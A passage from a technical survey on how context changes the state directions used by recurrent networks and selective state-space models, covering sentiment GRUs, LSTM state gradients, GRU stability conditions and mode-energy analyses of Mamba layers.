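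The product $w^\top \Delta B\,x$ estimates how much a first word changes the effect of a following word $x$ on the score. When the first word was "the", the product was close to zero for all 200 strongly positive or negative words tested. After "extremely", positive words counted as more positive and negative words as more negative. After "not", these changes were reversed.

These modifier words pushed the state off the line in only a few directions. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo collected the states that followed them, removed the component along the line, and found that two principal components explained 96.2% of the remaining variance. Negators and intensifiers occupied different parts of the same plane. The deflections decayed with average time constants of 2.6 tokens along one component and 4.3 along the other, so about a tenth of the deflection along the slower component remained after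 ten tokens. "Zero" and "five" moved the state only along the faster component. A short-lived effect suits these words because they usually come just before "stars".

The 96.2% describes where the states go, and a separate fit describes how the Jacobian changes there:

$$B(h) \approx B(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P}\big(m_p^\top(h-h^*)\big)\,M_p .$$

Each $m_p$ is a direction in the state and each $M_p$ is a fixed matrix. With one, two and three terms, the formula captured 83%, 96% and 98% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifier words. Three numbers computed from the state are therefore almost enough to predict how the network responds to its next input. The change can still span more than three directions, because each $M_p$ can affect many. The Frobenius norm also includes changes in the strength of the input's effect along an existing direction, so none of these figures measures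 the angle by which the controllable directions turned.

The same formula multiplies the state by the next input, so an edit along $m_p$ changes the score in proportion to $w^\top M_p x$, and observability therefore depends on the next word. Suppose "good" normally adds 1 to the score, and "not" deflects the state by 1 along a single direction with $w^\top M x = -2$ for "good". "Not good" then adds −1. Ignoring any direct effect on the readout, an edit that cancels the deflection changes the score by 2 if "good" comes next and by 0 if a blank token does. With a time constant of 4.3 tokens, the deflection halves after three tokens, and "good" would then add almost nothing.

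### Small directions that the task depends on

The modifier plane lay outside the two leading principal components of the state, which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had used to visualize the line attractor. They found the plane only by looking for changes in the input Jacobian. Principal components rank directions by variance over all positions, and a deflection that follows a few words and fades within ten tokens adds little to that variance. A controllability estimate based on the covariance of recorded states would also miss the plane if it kept only two directions.

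To test whether the plane mattered, they removed the state's component in a three-dimensional modifier subspace after every token. The network still kept a running score, but it no longer treated "awesome", "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" differently. Accuracy on the whole test set fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had a negligible effect. So most of what the GRU gained from word order came from directions that the leading components had missed.

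They also trained a GRU on an artificial language in which they knew how long each modifier's effect should last. Ordinary words were worth −2 to 2 points, an intensifier doubled the value of the next word, and a negator flipped the sign of the next four. The state left the line for one step after the intensifier and for four steps after the negator. Removing one fast-decaying component from the state cancelled the intensifier's effect on "bad", and removing a pair of components did the same for the negator. The input Jacobian at the new operating point reproduced about 92% of the full nonlinear effect on the score, so in this network, at least, the change in a derivative is a good guide to the effect of a whole word.

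A word's effect also depended on its position in the review. The GRU's learned initial state lay off the line, where it acted like an intensifier on the opening words. Projecting it out of the modifier plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. Words near the end got extra weight through a different mechanism. A word's effect on the score started large and took about 50 tokens to settle, mainly because of two directions with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens. A change along these directions affects the final score if the review is about to end, but mostly fades if 50 tokens remain. Adding 50 blank tokens to every review removed this effect and lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points.

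The table gives test accuracy for the other networks in the study, including results on IMDB film reviews.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| Ungated recurrent network | 92.96% | 89.55% |
| Update-gate network | 95.67% | 89.43% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

The update-gate network is a GRU without the reset gate, as the equations in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) show. It handled modifiers much as the GRU did, so the reset gate is not essential for this. The LSTM also had a low-dimensional modifier subspace with a similar layout. The ungated network had no clear modifier subspace and responded to "awful" in almost the same way with or without a preceding "not". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that the ungated network was hard to train, since it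 could in principle use the same mechanism, so the comparison does not show that gates are necessary.

They also gave the bag-of-words model decaying modifier effects and extra weight for the start and end of a review. On Yelp, this raised its accuracy to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap between the plain bag-of-words model and the GRU. On IMDB, the GRU was only 0.16 percentage points more accurate than the plain model, so how much such directions contribute to accuracy depends on the data.

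### What an average over a corpus leaves out

Sentiment classification requires one number at the end of a text, whereas a language model has to predict every word. *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* (Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to measure what LSTM language models retain from earlier words. A longer paper, *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models* (Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq, 2020), refined the method and applied it to more networks.

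They take the derivative of the state at position $t$ by the word vector $\tau$ positions earlier. In the notation used for time-varying Gramians, this is

$$G_{t,\tau} = \Phi(t,t-\tau)\,B_{t-\tau},$$

and the sum of $G_{t,\tau}G_{t,\tau}^\top$ over delays is the controllability Gramian $W_c(t)$. Verwimp and colleagues instead average the matrices $G_{t,\tau}$ themselves over all positions in a corpus, separately for each delay, and then compute a singular value decomposition. The longer paper first rescales the word vectors to have equal variance in every direction, so that a property does not look unimportant only because the network encodes it with large steps.

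The main model was an LSTM with 256 units, trained on 900,000 words of newspaper text from the Penn Treebank. The largest singular value of the averaged matrix fell quickly as the delay grew, though more slowly than an exponential. At delays beyond 40 words, five directions accounted for nearly all of the sum of the singular values. Three training runs from different random weights gave similar curves. An LSTM with random weights forgot much faster, and its memory narrowed to a few directions more slowly.

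The narrowing also depended on the amount of training data. Verwimp and colleagues trained two 512-unit LSTMs on Wikipedia text with the same vocabulary, one on 2 million words and the other on 100 million. In the model trained on more text, the share of the largest singular value was much lower and stopped rising after a delay of about ten words. The memory of a GRU trained on the newspaper text narrowed more slowly than the LSTM's. In an ungated network, the largest singular value was practically zero after 20 words, but this network had barely learned the task. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 648, compared with 104 for the LSTM and 108 for the GRU.

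Averaging the matrices before decomposing them can cancel effects that change sign with context. Suppose an input moves the state by $(1,1)$ in one context and by $(1,-1)$ in another. The average is $(1,0)$, so the input appears not to affect the second coordinate. Averaging the squared responses $GG^\top$ instead gives the identity matrix, in which both coordinates are equally controllable. In the sentiment GRU, "not" can reverse the effect of the next word on the score, and an average of signed gradients would shrink that effect. The five directions therefore describe the average response across contexts, and a single position could have more directions or different ones.

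An artificial task in the longer paper shows that averaging over all positions can hide real changes in a network's sensitivity. Each segment of the text began with a random token, followed by 15 copies of the token that had opened the previous segment. An LSTM with 50 units learned this almost perfectly. When Verwimp and colleagues averaged over all positions, the singular values declined as the delay grew. When they averaged only over the tokens that opened a segment, the values fell at first, rose again as the moment to reproduce the token approached, and dropped sharply at multiples of 16 positions.

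Some of this variation appears in averages by word class and by individual word. Nouns and verbs had the largest effect on the state, while conjunctions, prepositions and determiners had the smallest. The fitted decay rates correspond to a time constant of about 1.5 words for "the" and 9 words for "congressional". The largest singular value at zero delay was at least 3 for 99% of words that occurred fewer than ten times in the training text, but below 1 for 75% of words that occurred at least 500 times.

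Verwimp and colleagues take this to mean that the network better retains words that carry more content. Part of the gap may come from the averaging, because a common word appears in many contexts and its gradients can cancel across them, while a rare word has few occurrences to average over. Comparing the average of $GG^\top$ for both groups would separate the two explanations.

### One set of weights, two inputs

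Context can also change which input a network accumulates without much changing where the accumulated result goes. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained a 128-unit network on two streams of random numbers, labelled "motion" and "colour". A constant cue indicated which stream to add up. The network had no gates, so the result concerns context dependence in general.

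For each cue, the state moved along a line of approximate fixed points, and the two lines never existed at the same time. Near either line, the state Jacobian had one eigenvalue at 1, and all the others decayed quickly. Let $r$ be the right eigenvector for that eigenvalue, which points along the line, and let $\ell$ be the left eigenvector, scaled so that $\ell^\top r = 1$. If one input pushes the state by $b$, what remains after the other directions have decayed is

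$$r\,(\ell^\top b).$$

Smith and colleagues found that $\ell$ had a large component along the cued stream's input direction and was nearly perpendicular to the other stream's. Both streams moved the state briefly, but only the cued one left a lasting change. Both would contribute to a controllability Gramian with a horizon of one or two positions, while the cued stream would dominate over a long horizon. Changing the cue reverses the streams' roles without changing the weights.

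In one example from the same paper, a gated network's directions hardly changed. Smith and colleagues trained a GRU to generate the activity of 202 neurons recorded while a monkey made reaching movements. They trained it together with a linear approximation that could switch between operating points. After training, the approximation had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every timestep of all 2,296 trials. Joint training rewards networks that are easy to approximate in this way, so it may have favoured this simple solution. However, they also report that a GRU trained without the approximation had a broadly similar fixed-point structure. Gates allow the directions to change, but how much they change also depends on the task.

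### Does the state forget how it started?

The effect of "not" in the sentiment network fades within about ten tokens, but older text could still affect the operating point in other ways. If a network reads the same passage after two different introductions, it starts the passage in two different states. If these states converge, the Jacobians converge too, and recent text is enough to determine the operating point. If they don't, an estimate made on the passage also depends on the introduction.

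Control theorists call the first case incremental input-to-state stability. A network has this property if any two runs $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$\lVert h^a_t - h^b_t\rVert \le \beta\big(\lVert h^a_0-h^b_0\rVert,\,t\big) + \gamma\Big(\max_{s}\lVert u^a_s-u^b_s\rVert\Big),$$

where $\beta$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows and $\gamma$ is zero when the inputs are identical. Two runs with the same inputs therefore end up in the same state, and after a long enough run the state is a function of the input history. The controllability Gramian is then a function of that history too.

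*LSTM Neural Networks* (Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that LSTMs have the weaker property of input-to-state stability under certain limits on the weights. This property is not enough, because it keeps the state bounded when the inputs are bounded, but two runs with the same inputs could still settle in different places.

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, derived a condition on the weights that guarantees incremental stability for a GRU. With the symbols used for the GRU earlier, it is

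$$\lVert U\rVert\Big(\bar r+\tfrac14\lVert U_r\rVert\Big) + \frac{1+\bar h}{4\,(1-\bar z)}\,\lVert U_z\rVert < 1 .$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the largest absolute row sum of a matrix, and $\bar r$, $\bar z$ and $\bar h$ are upper bounds on the reset gate, the update gate and the size of the candidate when all inputs and states lie between −1 and 1. The condition requires that the copy, candidate and gate-sensitivity terms in the state Jacobian together shrink any difference between two states, even when each term is as large as possible.

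In a real network, these terms seldom reach their maximum together. If the bound on the update gate is 0.99, the row sums of $U_z$ must be below 0.04 even if every other term on the left-hand side is zero, so the previous state could have almost no influence on the update gate. A GRU that holds information for a hundred positions will therefore usually fail the condition, whether or not it eventually forgets.

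Large networks can fail the condition before training starts. Because $\bar r$ is never below 0.5, the condition requires the absolute row sums of $U$ to be below 2. In a GRU with 256 units and initial weights drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, the range that Verwimp and colleagues used, the average absolute row sum is 6.4. Yet the eigenvalues of $U$ have magnitudes of at most about 0.46. With no input and zero biases, small differences between states near zero would shrink by almost 40% per position.

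Bonassi and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they trained two GRUs, each with three layers of seven units, to predict water levels in a system of four tanks. They penalised violations of the condition in only one GRU. After training, the left side of the condition was below 0.95 in every layer of the penalised network and above 3,000 in the other. The penalised network scored 97.05% and the other 97.21%, where 100% is a perfect prediction. Both started each test from a random state, so the effect of the starting state must have largely faded in the unpenalised network too, although the condition could not guarantee that it would.

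For LSTMs, Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, bound the gap between two runs with a two-by-two matrix, with one row for the cell state and one for the output state. Its entries combine weight norms with the largest values the gates can take, and the network is incrementally stable if both eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. The bound on the cell state contains the factor $1/(1-\bar f)$, where $\bar f$ is the largest possible forget-gate value, so the same difficulty arises for an LSTM with a long memory as for a GRU. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) says the GRU condition is conservative because it uses worst-case norms and slope limits that must hold everywhere.

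Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, relaxed the LSTM condition. No entry of the output state can exceed the largest output-gate value times the tanh of the largest cell value, which is a smaller limit than the 1 used in the older bounds. Using this smaller limit tightens the bounds on all the gates, which lowers the limit on the cell, and the calculation can then be repeated. In 20 LSTMs with random weights, 20 rounds lowered the larger eigenvalue magnitude by 32% on average, and all 20 networks then met the condition.

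Yoshihara and colleagues also turned the condition into an upper bound on recovery time, the number of steps the output needs to return to normal after an input disturbance. The extra rounds improved this bound much less for LSTMs trained to predict a water level than for random networks. The researchers expect the bound to become less accurate, and the drawbacks of enforcing stability to grow, in tasks that need long memory.

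Language modeling is such a task. In *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018), Miller and Hardt found that their LSTM language models violated a stability condition that covers every input and every pair of states, but were stable when tested on actual text. A single step could still push two states apart, but after about 80 steps in a character-level model, or 100 in a word-level model, the states ended up closer together.

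The models may still retain some information after 100 words. If each block of 100 words reduced the gap by only 10%, the gap would take 22 blocks, or 2,200 words, to fall below a tenth of its original size. Verwimp and colleagues cite work by Khandelwal and others in which a language model used about 200 words of context on average, but retained only the general meaning of words beyond about the nearest 50. A passage of a few dozen words may therefore be too short to determine the operating point.

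### Networks that keep their past

Some networks solve their task because their states do not converge. Two copies of the sentiment GRU that start at different points on the line and then read the same neutral words should stay apart for a long time, since the distance between them reflects earlier praise or criticism. An exact line attractor rules out incremental stability. If the attractor is only approximate, the states may eventually converge, but over many more tokens than the few for which a modifier's effect lasts.

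Maheswaranathan and Sussillo kept the starting point $h^*$ fixed throughout their modifier analysis, so their figures show how words change the Jacobian from one running score. They do not show whether the position on the line also changes the directions, for example whether "not" has the same effect after a page of praise as after a page of complaints.

Smith and colleagues also trained a GRU with 100 units to remember the last nonzero signal on each of three channels. Each signal had two possible values, and the network formed eight fixed points, one for each combination. When all three channels stay at zero for a long time, two runs can remain near different fixed points despite identical inputs, so the operating point depends on signals from arbitrarily far back.

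A stored value like this can control a gate. For example, a GRU unit with an update gate near 0 and an open reset gate can follow $h_1 \mapsto \tanh(2h_1)$. Without input, it settles at 0.96 or −0.96, depending on its starting sign. If a second unit multiplies its own content by $\sigma(4h_1)$ at each position, that factor is 0.98 at the positive value and 0.02 at the negative one. An edit to the second unit then either lasts for dozens of positions or disappears almost at once, and the text of the current passage isn't enough to tell which will happen.

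A direct test is to run the network on the same passage after several different introductions and track both the states and the leading subspaces. The distance between states is not a reliable measure of how much the subspaces differ. On a line attractor, the states may stay far apart while the Jacobians are nearly equal, and when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, almost identical states can have different leading directions.

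## How much does context change state usage in selective state-space models?

In a Mamba-1 layer, the gates depend only on the layer's input and the modes do not mix, so a researcher can calculate each mode's exact contribution to the output on a given text. Bhattacharya used this to test whether the same modes contribute most to a layer's output in different texts. They mostly do, but in some layers a few high-energy modes change with the text, and choosing the set of modes for each text gives about half the error of using a fixed set.

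### Splitting the output into modes

In one channel, mode $i$ contributes

$$m_{t,i} = \mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)\,C_{t,i}\,h_{t,i}$$

to the output at position $t$. The channel's output is the sum of these contributions plus the term that passes the input straight through. Dropping a set $S$ of modes therefore changes the output by exactly the sum of their contributions. Over a window of $L$ positions, the squared error is

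$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{i\in S} m_{t,i}\Big)^2 = \sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} G_{ij},\qquad G_{ij}=\sum_{t=1}^{L} m_{t,i}\,m_{t,j}.$$

With 16 modes, the matrix $G$ has 136 distinct entries. A single run over the text produces all of them, which is enough to calculate the error for any of the 65,536 possible sets of modes.

The diagonal entry $G_{ii}$ is the energy of mode $i$. The off-diagonal entries show whether two modes reinforce or cancel each other. If one mode contributes 3 and another −3 at every position, dropping either one produces a squared error of 9 per position, but dropping both leaves the output unchanged. Ranking modes by energy alone can therefore be misleading, although Bhattacharya found that the off-diagonal entries made little difference in most layers.

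To check the formula, Bhattacharya dropped modes in running models and measured the error inside the layer. Across 4,464 combinations of model, layer, text and number of modes kept, the median discrepancy between predicted and measured error was about one part in a million. In Mamba-2, the formula is exact only up to the normalisation step.

### A fixed set against a set for each window

Bhattacharya tested five Mamba-1 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, two Mamba-2 models, and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, which has the same kind of layer as Mamba-1. The text consisted of 96 windows of 1,024 tokens, divided equally among English prose, code and technical writing. Half the windows were for calibration and half for testing.

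The fixed rule keeps the $r$ modes of each channel that had the highest average energy on the calibration windows. The per-window rule keeps the $r$ modes with the highest energy in the test window itself. The migration gap compares their errors:

$$\rho = \frac{E_{\text{per-window}}}{E_{\text{fixed}}},$$

where $E$ is the square root of the total squared error divided by the total squared output, summed over channels and windows.

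Suppose a channel has four modes with average calibration energies of 10, 4, 3 and 1, and $r=2$. The fixed rule keeps the first two modes. In a test window with energies (10, 6, 1, 1), the per-window rule keeps the same two, so both rules lose an energy of 2. In a window with energies (10, 1, 6, 1), the fixed rule loses 7, while the per-window rule keeps the first and third modes and loses 2. Ignoring the off-diagonal entries, $\rho=\sqrt{(2+2)/(2+7)}=0.67$ over the two windows.

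In the window where the rules differ, the extra loss of 5 is the energy of the mode that entered the top two minus the energy of the mode it replaced. Bhattacharya proves this in general when the off-diagonal entries are ignored, so the per-window rule can never do worse. Chance variation between windows is enough to push $\rho$ below 1, so only the size of the gap is informative.

With half of the modes kept, $\rho$ was between 0.44 and 0.57 in the most affected layer of each model, where the per-window set lost 19 to 32% as much energy as the fixed set. The effect did not shrink with scale. The lowest values of $\rho$ were 0.51 to 0.54 in the Mamba-1 models and 0.48 in Falcon-Mamba.

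The sets of modes changed less than one might expect from these ratios. Bhattacharya also measured the Jaccard distance between sets, which is the fraction of their combined modes that appear in only one set. In the smallest Mamba-1 model, the median distance was 0.22 between two halves of the same window and 0.29 between windows from different domains. For sets of eight, these distances correspond to about 7.0 and 6.6 shared modes, while two random sets would share four on average.

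The distance was greater between domains than within them in all 368 layers of the eight models. But in a pilot run the ratio of between-domain to within-domain distance was 1.28, below the threshold of 1.5 that Bhattacharya had set in advance. The change in membership is therefore consistent but small. The fixed set's extra error depends on how much energy the few changing modes carry, and counting the changes weighted by energy predicted this error better than a plain count.

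### Which signal changes the modes?

Bhattacharya replaced the write map, the read map and the timestep in turn with their averages over the corpus, then reran the layer and remeasured $\rho$.

| Signal held at its average | Mamba-1 130M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write map $B_t$ | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read map $C_t$ | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Timestep $\Delta_t$ | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

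The Mamba-1 column gives the median over layers 14 to 17, where the gap is widest, and the Mamba-2 columns give medians over all layers. Freezing the write map almost closes the gap, while freezing the timestep hardly affects it. Writing out the recurrence for one Mamba-1 channel shows why:

$$m_{t,i} = \mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)\,C_{t,i}\sum_{s\le t} e^{A_i(\Delta_{s+1}+\dots+\Delta_t)}\,\Delta_s\,B_{s,i}\,u_s .$$

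The write and read maps have a separate entry for each mode, but all modes in a channel share one timestep, so the factor $\Delta_s$ scales every mode's write equally. The timestep can change the balance between modes only through the decay, where a large value favours slow modes over fast ones. When two modes decay at the same rate, the timestep cannot strengthen one and weaken the other, whereas the write map can do so at any token.

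The timestep, which *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) calls the selection gate, still matters because a large value can shrink every mode without changing which ones are largest.

The timestep is also an incomplete guide to which tokens matter. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) found that, in a Mamba model that classifies lung nodules, gating the timestep was neither necessary nor sufficient to remove a token's influence. Masking the token before the short convolution and giving it no weight at the final readout did remove it. The largest change in the model's output scores was then exactly zero in all 15 trained versions, compared with 4.1 to 6.7 when these conditions did not hold.

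Freezing a signal also changes the size of a layer's output, which could have distorted the comparison. Bhattacharya rescaled the outputs of layers with a frozen write map to their original energy, and $\rho$ changed only from 0.964 to 0.968.

In another control, only the write map varied and the other two signals stayed at their averages. The resulting $\rho$ of 0.87 is a drop from 1 less than half as large as in the original result of 0.70, although Bhattacharya calls the write map "largely sufficient" on this basis. Freezing the read map alone also removed nearly half of the original drop. The two maps multiply each other in every mode's contribution, so a mode contributes most when earlier tokens wrote to it and later tokens read from it. Most of the effect requires a varying write map, and much of it requires a varying read map as well.

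### Slow modes and middle layers

A mode's time constant is roughly $1/(|A_i|\bar\Delta)$ tokens, where $\bar\Delta$ is the channel's average timestep. To see which modes moved in and out of the top $r$ most across contexts, Bhattacharya computed $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of contexts in which a mode was in the top $r$. This score is 0 for a mode that is in the top $r$ in every context or in none, and 1 for a mode that is in the top $r$ in half of them.

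The score was about 0.3 for fast modes and 0.78 for the slowest tenth, in both the 130M and the 790M models. A mode with a score of 0.78 is selected in either about 27% or about 73% of contexts. The median energy of the slow modes was also more than ten times that of the fast modes. A slow mode adds up writes over a long stretch, while a fast mode holds little beyond the last few, so the slow mode's content depends more on earlier text.

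The effect also varied with depth. In Mamba-1 models up to 790M, the affected layers formed a continuous band about 60 to 75% of the way through the network, and the last layers used nearly the same modes for every text. In the larger Mamba-1 models and Falcon-Mamba, the affected layers were scattered through the early and middle parts of the network. In Mamba-2 they occurred at all depths.

Bhattacharya counted the modes in use with the participation ratio, $(\sum_i G_{ii})^2/\sum_i G_{ii}^2$, which equals $k$ when $k$ modes share the energy equally. In the Mamba-1 models and Falcon-Mamba, this ratio rose from about two at the ends of the network to between five and eight in the middle, where the migration gap was widest.

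### What it costs the whole model

The exact errors of individual layers do not sum to the error of the whole network, so Bhattacharya kept half of the modes in every layer and measured perplexity directly on 72 new windows.

| Model | Fixed half | Half chosen per window | All modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 14.16 | 11.84 | 12.38 |
| Mamba-1 790M | 8.78 | 7.75 | 8.05 |
| Mamba-1 1.4B | 8.25 | 7.31 | 7.52 |
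| Mamba-1 2.8B | 7.43 | 6.66 | 6.82 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 4.82 | 4.44 | 4.48 |
| Mamba-2 130M | 13.58 | 11.00 | 12.30 |
| Mamba-2 780M | 8.53 | 7.33 | 8.07 |

The per-window choice beat even the full model, but the comparison was unfair because the choice used mode energies from the whole window. That includes the tokens the model then had to predict, so the choice carried information about them. When Bhattacharya chose the modes from the first 512 tokens and scored only the remaining 512, the advantage disappeared. In the 130M model, perplexity on the second half was 10.37 with all modes, 12.19 with the fixed set, 11.69 with the set chosen from the first half, and 10.14 with the set chosen from the whole window.

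Across models, choosing modes based on the first half recovered 18 to 26% of the gain over the fixed set. Choosing them based on the first 256 tokens recovered 2 to 6%, as did using one set for each domain. A linear classifier could identify the domain (prose, code or technical text) from a layer's mode energies with 99.7% accuracy, but knowing the domain barely helped in choosing the modes.

So most of the changes occur within a domain, and often within a document. Bhattacharya found that the set of leading modes stops resembling earlier sets over a few hundred tokens, so a ranking computed at the start of a document may be out of date before the end.

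A fixed ranking is still quite informative. Keeping eight random modes per channel in the 130M model raised perplexity to 127, compared with 14.16 for the fixed set. Ranking modes by timestep activity, which Bhattacharya associates with the pruning method in *PerfMamba* (2025), gave 52.5. That failure fits the frozen-signal results, since a channel's modes all share the same timestep. Methods that score states by their effect on the output, such as *GHOST* (2026), also choose one fixed set.

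The accuracy lost by using a fixed set also depends on the task. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, keeping the same half of the modes for every passage cut the 790M model's accuracy from 63% to 41%, and a set chosen for each passage recovered 86% of the loss. On two question-answering tests that need little long-range memory, dropping half of the modes made almost no difference. No window or task was longer than 1,024 tokens. Since the slow modes change most, the effect could be larger on longer texts, but Bhattacharya did not test this.

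### What a mode contributed and what an edit could do

The matrix $G$ resembles a Gramian, but its entries depend on the value each mode held. An observability Gramian measures the response to a change of a given size regardless of that value, so the two can differ completely.

Suppose a mode with negligible decay receives a write of +1 and then a write of −1. It now holds zero and contributes nothing to later outputs, so its energy over those later positions is zero. Its controllability over the two writes is 2, because changing either written signal would have changed its value. If each of the next two tokens reads the mode with a weight of 1, its observability is also 2, and adding 1 to the mode changes both outputs by 1. Someone using mode energy to find a harmless place for an edit might therefore wrongly choose this mode.

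The energies exactly describe one intervention, removing a mode's contribution throughout a window while the layer's inputs stay fixed. They are therefore the relevant quantity for pruning. The time-varying Gramians are the better guide for adding a vector to the state.

Mode energies also depend on the network's own coordinates. If two modes hold $(1,1)$ in one text and $(1,-1)$ in another, their energies are the same under equal read weights, although the two states are 90 degrees apart. If two modes exchange energies, their ranking changes but the plane that contains both stays the same. The migration gap therefore cannot be converted into principal angles.

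In Mamba-1, the coordinates have a clear meaning because each mode has its own decay rate. In Mamba-2, all coordinates of a head decay together, and rotating the write and read maps by the same matrix leaves the recurrence's output unchanged. Nazari and Rusch (2026) prove the same invariance for Gated DeltaNet in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*. They add that the coordinates are not completely arbitrary in a trained network, because a short convolution filters each one separately before the recurrence and a rotation would misalign them with their filters. Still, the balanced subspaces of Mamba-2 models show that the important directions are largely mixtures of coordinates, so Bhattacharya's results are less informative about directions in Mamba-2 than in Mamba-1.

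### Scoring tokens instead of modes

A method for vision models comes closer to a Gramian but answers a different question. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, wanted to know which patches of an image influence a state-space model's output. Their influence score for the patch at position $k$ adds up the size of its effect on its own output and every later one:

$$s_k = \sum_{j\ge k}\big\lVert C_j\,A_j\cdots A_{k+1}\,B_k\big\rVert .$$

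The first measure tried was each patch's effect on the final state, but the last patches in the scanning order dominated it because the effects of earlier patches had decayed. Summing each patch's effect over all later outputs reduces this bias and suits image classifiers, which average the outputs over positions.

The score depends on context because it combines controllability and observability along the actual sequence. But it reduces all the modes to one number per patch, so it does not show which modes carried the influence. It also changes only the written signal and keeps the gates fixed, although a different patch would change the gates too. The paper's algorithm does not quite match its formula, because it adds the later effects before taking their magnitude. Effects of +1 on one output and −1 on another add up to 2 in the formula but 0 in the algorithm.

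Mabrok and Zafari also propose a faster Gramian version for diagonal layers. For each mode, it computes $C_k^2B_k^2/(1-a_k^2)$, where $a_k$ is the decay at position $k$, as though that position's coefficients applied forever. It therefore ignores how later tokens change a patch's influence. In the earlier two-token example, token P would score $1/(1-0.81)=5.26$ whatever came next, but its true summed squared effect over three positions is 2.47 if PP follows and 1 if QQ follows.

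The experiments used only the Jacobian version, on breast X-rays, skin lesions and blood cells. High scores covered most of the image in the first layer and concentrated on fewer patches in deeper layers. The evidence consists of heat maps and score distributions. These show where the influence lies, but not whether different images use different state directions.

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, applied the score to three Mamba language models with 130 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Recent tokens had the most influence, and most of the influence arose in the middle and late layers. Content words scored higher than function words in only one of the two larger models, so this pattern may depend on the training data.

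### Counting directions instead of naming them

Some measures avoid the choice of coordinates by counting directions. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, divide the time-varying Hankel singular values at a given position by their sum, compute the entropy of the result and take its exponential. Two equal values give an effective state size of 2, and two values in the ratio 9 to 1 give 1.38.

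In Falcon-Mamba 7B, the effective state size dropped sharply at a marker that separates one text from the next. Replacing the marker with a full stop made the drop much smaller. Parnichkun and colleagues then trained four one-billion-parameter models under identical conditions. The effective state size dropped clearly at separators in a gated linear-attention model, whose decay depends on the input, but only slightly in a similar model with fixed decay.

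Input-dependent decay therefore affects how much of the past can reach the output, even though Bhattacharya found that the timestep hardly affects which modes carry it. These effects are separate, since the effective state size could stay the same while every direction changed, or shrink while the remaining directions stayed the same.

The same distinction applies to *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the effective rank of a head's state matrix depends very little on context. The paper studied Qwen3-Next, a language model that combines Gated DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention. At each position, it counted the singular values of a head's state matrix that exceeded one ten-thousandth of the largest. The count approached the maximum of 128 in some heads and stayed near zero in others.

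The ordering of the heads was stable. The rank correlation between widely separated positions, such as 128 and 2,048, was above 0.90 in most layers, and the same heads had high ranks on encyclopaedia text, code and mathematical papers. The exception was text that repeated the same characters or numbers in a loop, where the rank fell and oscillated with the repetition.

A head's state can keep the same rank while its subspace changes. For example, a head of rank one could store its content along $(1,0)$ in one text and $(0,1)$ in another. Sun and colleagues note that the entries of the state matrix varied considerably with the data, but they did not compare its directions, so their results are compatible with Bhattacharya's.

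The threshold also makes weak directions count as much as strong ones. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.01 has rank 128. Nazari and Rusch instead divide the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square, which gives 1.01 here. A head can therefore have full rank even when almost all of its energy is in a single direction.

Sun and colleagues then removed heads to see which ones mattered. The table shows accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a long text.

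| Version of Qwen3-Next | No heads removed | High-rank heads removed | Low-rank heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 93.8% | 90.6% | 46.9% |
| Thinking | 90.6% | 62.5% | 43.8% |

The paper concludes that the high-rank heads are largely redundant. This fits the Instruct model, but the Thinking model lost 28 percentage points without them. In both models, the number of directions a state occupied poorly predicted its importance.

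### Mamba-3, gated delta networks and hybrids

No one appears to have measured the migration gap in Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet, or hybrids of recurrent layers and attention. *Mamba-3* (2026) compares total state size with perplexity, but this comparison does not show which parts of the state a given text uses.

Mamba-3 would also need a different unit of measurement, the pair of state coordinates. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, explain that each token shrinks and rotates these pairs. Because the rotation moves content between the two coordinates of a pair, only the whole pair can be treated as a mode. Switching between fixed and rotating coordinates changes each member's contribution to the output but not the pair's combined contribution.

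Liang and Song tested how writing and reading depend on the rotation in models with 1.5 billion parameters by removing it during the last 100 tokens of 64,000-token texts. In one version of the model, perplexity rose ninefold when they removed the rotation from the write map and twelvefold when they removed it from the read map, but only about twofold when they removed it from both. The two maps therefore have to use matching directions, but the experiment does not show whether those directions differ between texts.

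In Gated DeltaNet, the output is still a sum over the rows of the state, so the matrix $G$ would give the exact error from leaving rows out of the read. It would not give the error from deleting rows from the state, because the transition mixes rows, so deleting one changes the later values of the others.

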